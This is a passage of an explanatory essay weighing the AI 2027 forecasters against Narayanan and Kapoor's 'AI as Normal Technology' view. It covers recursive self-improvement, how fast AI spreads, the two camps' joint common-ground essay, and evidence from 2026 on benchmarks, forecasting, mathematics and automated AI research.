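The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in mid-2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expected the loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and argued that slow diffusion would hardly affect it. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they can adopt each one at once.

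The reply also accepts that progress would be continuous. It compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it." The dispute about effects is therefore more about how steep the slope is than about whether there is a literal jump.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster AI research wouldn't remove bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. The AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might shorten the paperwork, but a trial to detect harm after five years of treatment still takes five years, unless someone finds another way to get the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker for software, mathematics and cyberattacks,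 because they involve no patients.

If rapid progress would come from automating AI research, AGI may be the wrong threshold to watch. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Recursive AI" separately from AGI and think it could arrive before or after. A system could automate AI research without being able to visit a housebound client or judge a piece of music. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point, and they support early warning systems for recursive self-improvement even though they doubt its predicted consequences.

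### Would a general system spread faster?

The AI Futures Project also disputes the historical pattern. It argues that AI is easy to fit into existing work because people can consult it much as they would a junior colleague. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything.

In a September 2025 guide to their views in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures mix very different uses. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. People had gained access to AI very quickly but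 were slower to develop the habits that make it productive.

We can't tell from figures about chatbots what would happen with a system that could learn any job. People had to redesign factories and retrain workers to use electricity, but a machine that could do the work of an engineer, a manager and an instructor could help with every stage of its own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that AI can't yet do, but moving won't help them if the machine learns the new tasks faster than they can.

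How soon such a system could exist depends partly on how much practice it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took over two decades because safety limited how quickly companies could test them on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On that view, self-driving cars were delayed because they needed too much data, and later machines may need less. Legislators, unions and customers could still slow down a machine that learns quickly, and they would be the main obstacle left.

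### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps met at a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They then wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published late that year.

The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do almost everything people can do as well as they do, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that if people develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all.

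Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AGI is not a milestone, but they concede less here than it may appear. The definition already includes low cost and reliability, and the agreement applies only to systems that people have deployed. Their objection had been to the idea that passing a laboratory test would transform the world. They still think that strong AGI depends on the environment as well as the system, and that developing it will require long experience of real work, which limits the pace.

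| | AI 2027 authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When strong AGI arrives | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| How it arrives | AI companies automate AI research | Through feedback from use in the real world |
| How to stay safe | Alignment becomes essential, because other controls will probably fail | Other forms of control help even if alignment fails |

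Both camps think that nobody has solved alignment (training AI to act in line with human values and expectations) and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Both also expected AI to outscore experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028, but thought it might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029.

Both camps expect gradual effects until strong AGI arrives, so gradual effects before then can't show which of them is right. US job data up to mid-2026, which show no detectable fall in total employment in occupations exposed to AI, are consistent with either view.

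### What 2026 did to each side's claims

AI mastered benchmarks at least as fast as the joint essay had suggested. The essay listed ARC-AGI-3 among the tests AI might master by 2027 or 2028, and Astra did so in September 2026, at least when its reasoning was preserved.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard such progress as evidence against their thesis, which concerns how slowly capabilities turn into effects. That makes the thesis hard to test, but they did make some predictions about capability, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The tie is consistent with the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor think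 good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, which implies that the bots should now stop gaining.

Mathematics is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, apart from a few possible counterexamples in narrow domains. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, the company said that a stronger internal model had generated the proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. Narayanan also argues that AI does best where success is easy to check, as it is with a formal proof. But that explains only how a correct answer can be recognised. Solving a problem that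 mathematicians had failed to solve for generations would presumably take some new ideas as well.

The evidence on automated AI research is mixed. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues describe a test based on two unpublished AI papers. They gave AI agents each paper's research question, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for AI models.

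Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The researchers also acknowledge that their well-known position in this debate could have influenced the study. Still, the result suggests that judgement about what to pursue remained a bottleneck in mid-2026. This doesn't contradict AI 2027, which forecast that even the model of January 2027 would have only mediocre research taste.

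Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides evidence for the other side. The company reports that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this is speeding up its work. It says that full recursive self-improvement has not happened and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Anthropic knows its own research best, but it has a commercial interest in how advanced that research appears.

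Narayanan and Kapoor now put more emphasis on recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide they explained why they didn't discuss it much, and admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By the 2026 keynote, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay of 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on its agenda.

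The November essay keeps the claim that human and organisational change will set the pace. It charts views by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues accuse many AI executives of ignoring the bottlenecks and some critics of AI of treating existing institutions as fixed. They want to avoid both mistakes, so if clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to ask how to make trials faster. They also criticise bans on AI legal advice. The essay treats rules that earlier served mainly to explain why AI's effects would be slow as rules that people might need to reform. If the reformers succeed, AI will spread faster than the history of electricity suggests.

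### Should forecasts assume AGI?

The AI 2027 team has pressed the two to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor decline, saying that such scenarios are "only a meaningful activity within their worldview", because people's choices could lead to radically different futures. But they do make a bold forecast that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. It has less detail than a scenario and a much later date on which to check it.

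Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection is that "if AGI arrives" is a poor condition for a forecast. For example, a forecaster might be asked whether a wills lawyer will still have paid work five years after AGI. If AGI means a score of 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, the forecaster still has to estimate the system's price, progress in robots for home visits, and what licensing law will allow. If it means strong AGI that people have already deployed, most of the answer is part of the assumption, because such a system can do the lawyer's work at better value for money.

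Karger and colleagues partly avoided the problem in their survey of economists by describing specific abilities, prices and levels of reliability. Forecasters could go further and give separate estimates for when a system can do the work, when the law allows it and when firms adopt it. They could also divide capability, as Narayanan does in his keynote. He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike intelligence, the ability to do economically valuable work and superintelligence as four dimensions, none of which implies another.

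The logic of models such as Korinek and Suh's holds whether or not anyone could recognise the day full automation arrived. But assuming there is such a day becomes a problem when people use it to decide when to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects long before AI is humanlike in every respect, and the AI 2027 team thinks AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI.

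The two camps have been working together on measurements that could tell their predicted futures apart before either arrives. The speed of AI research with and without AI's help is an obvious candidate, since the camps disagree about it and researchers can measure it without defining AGI.
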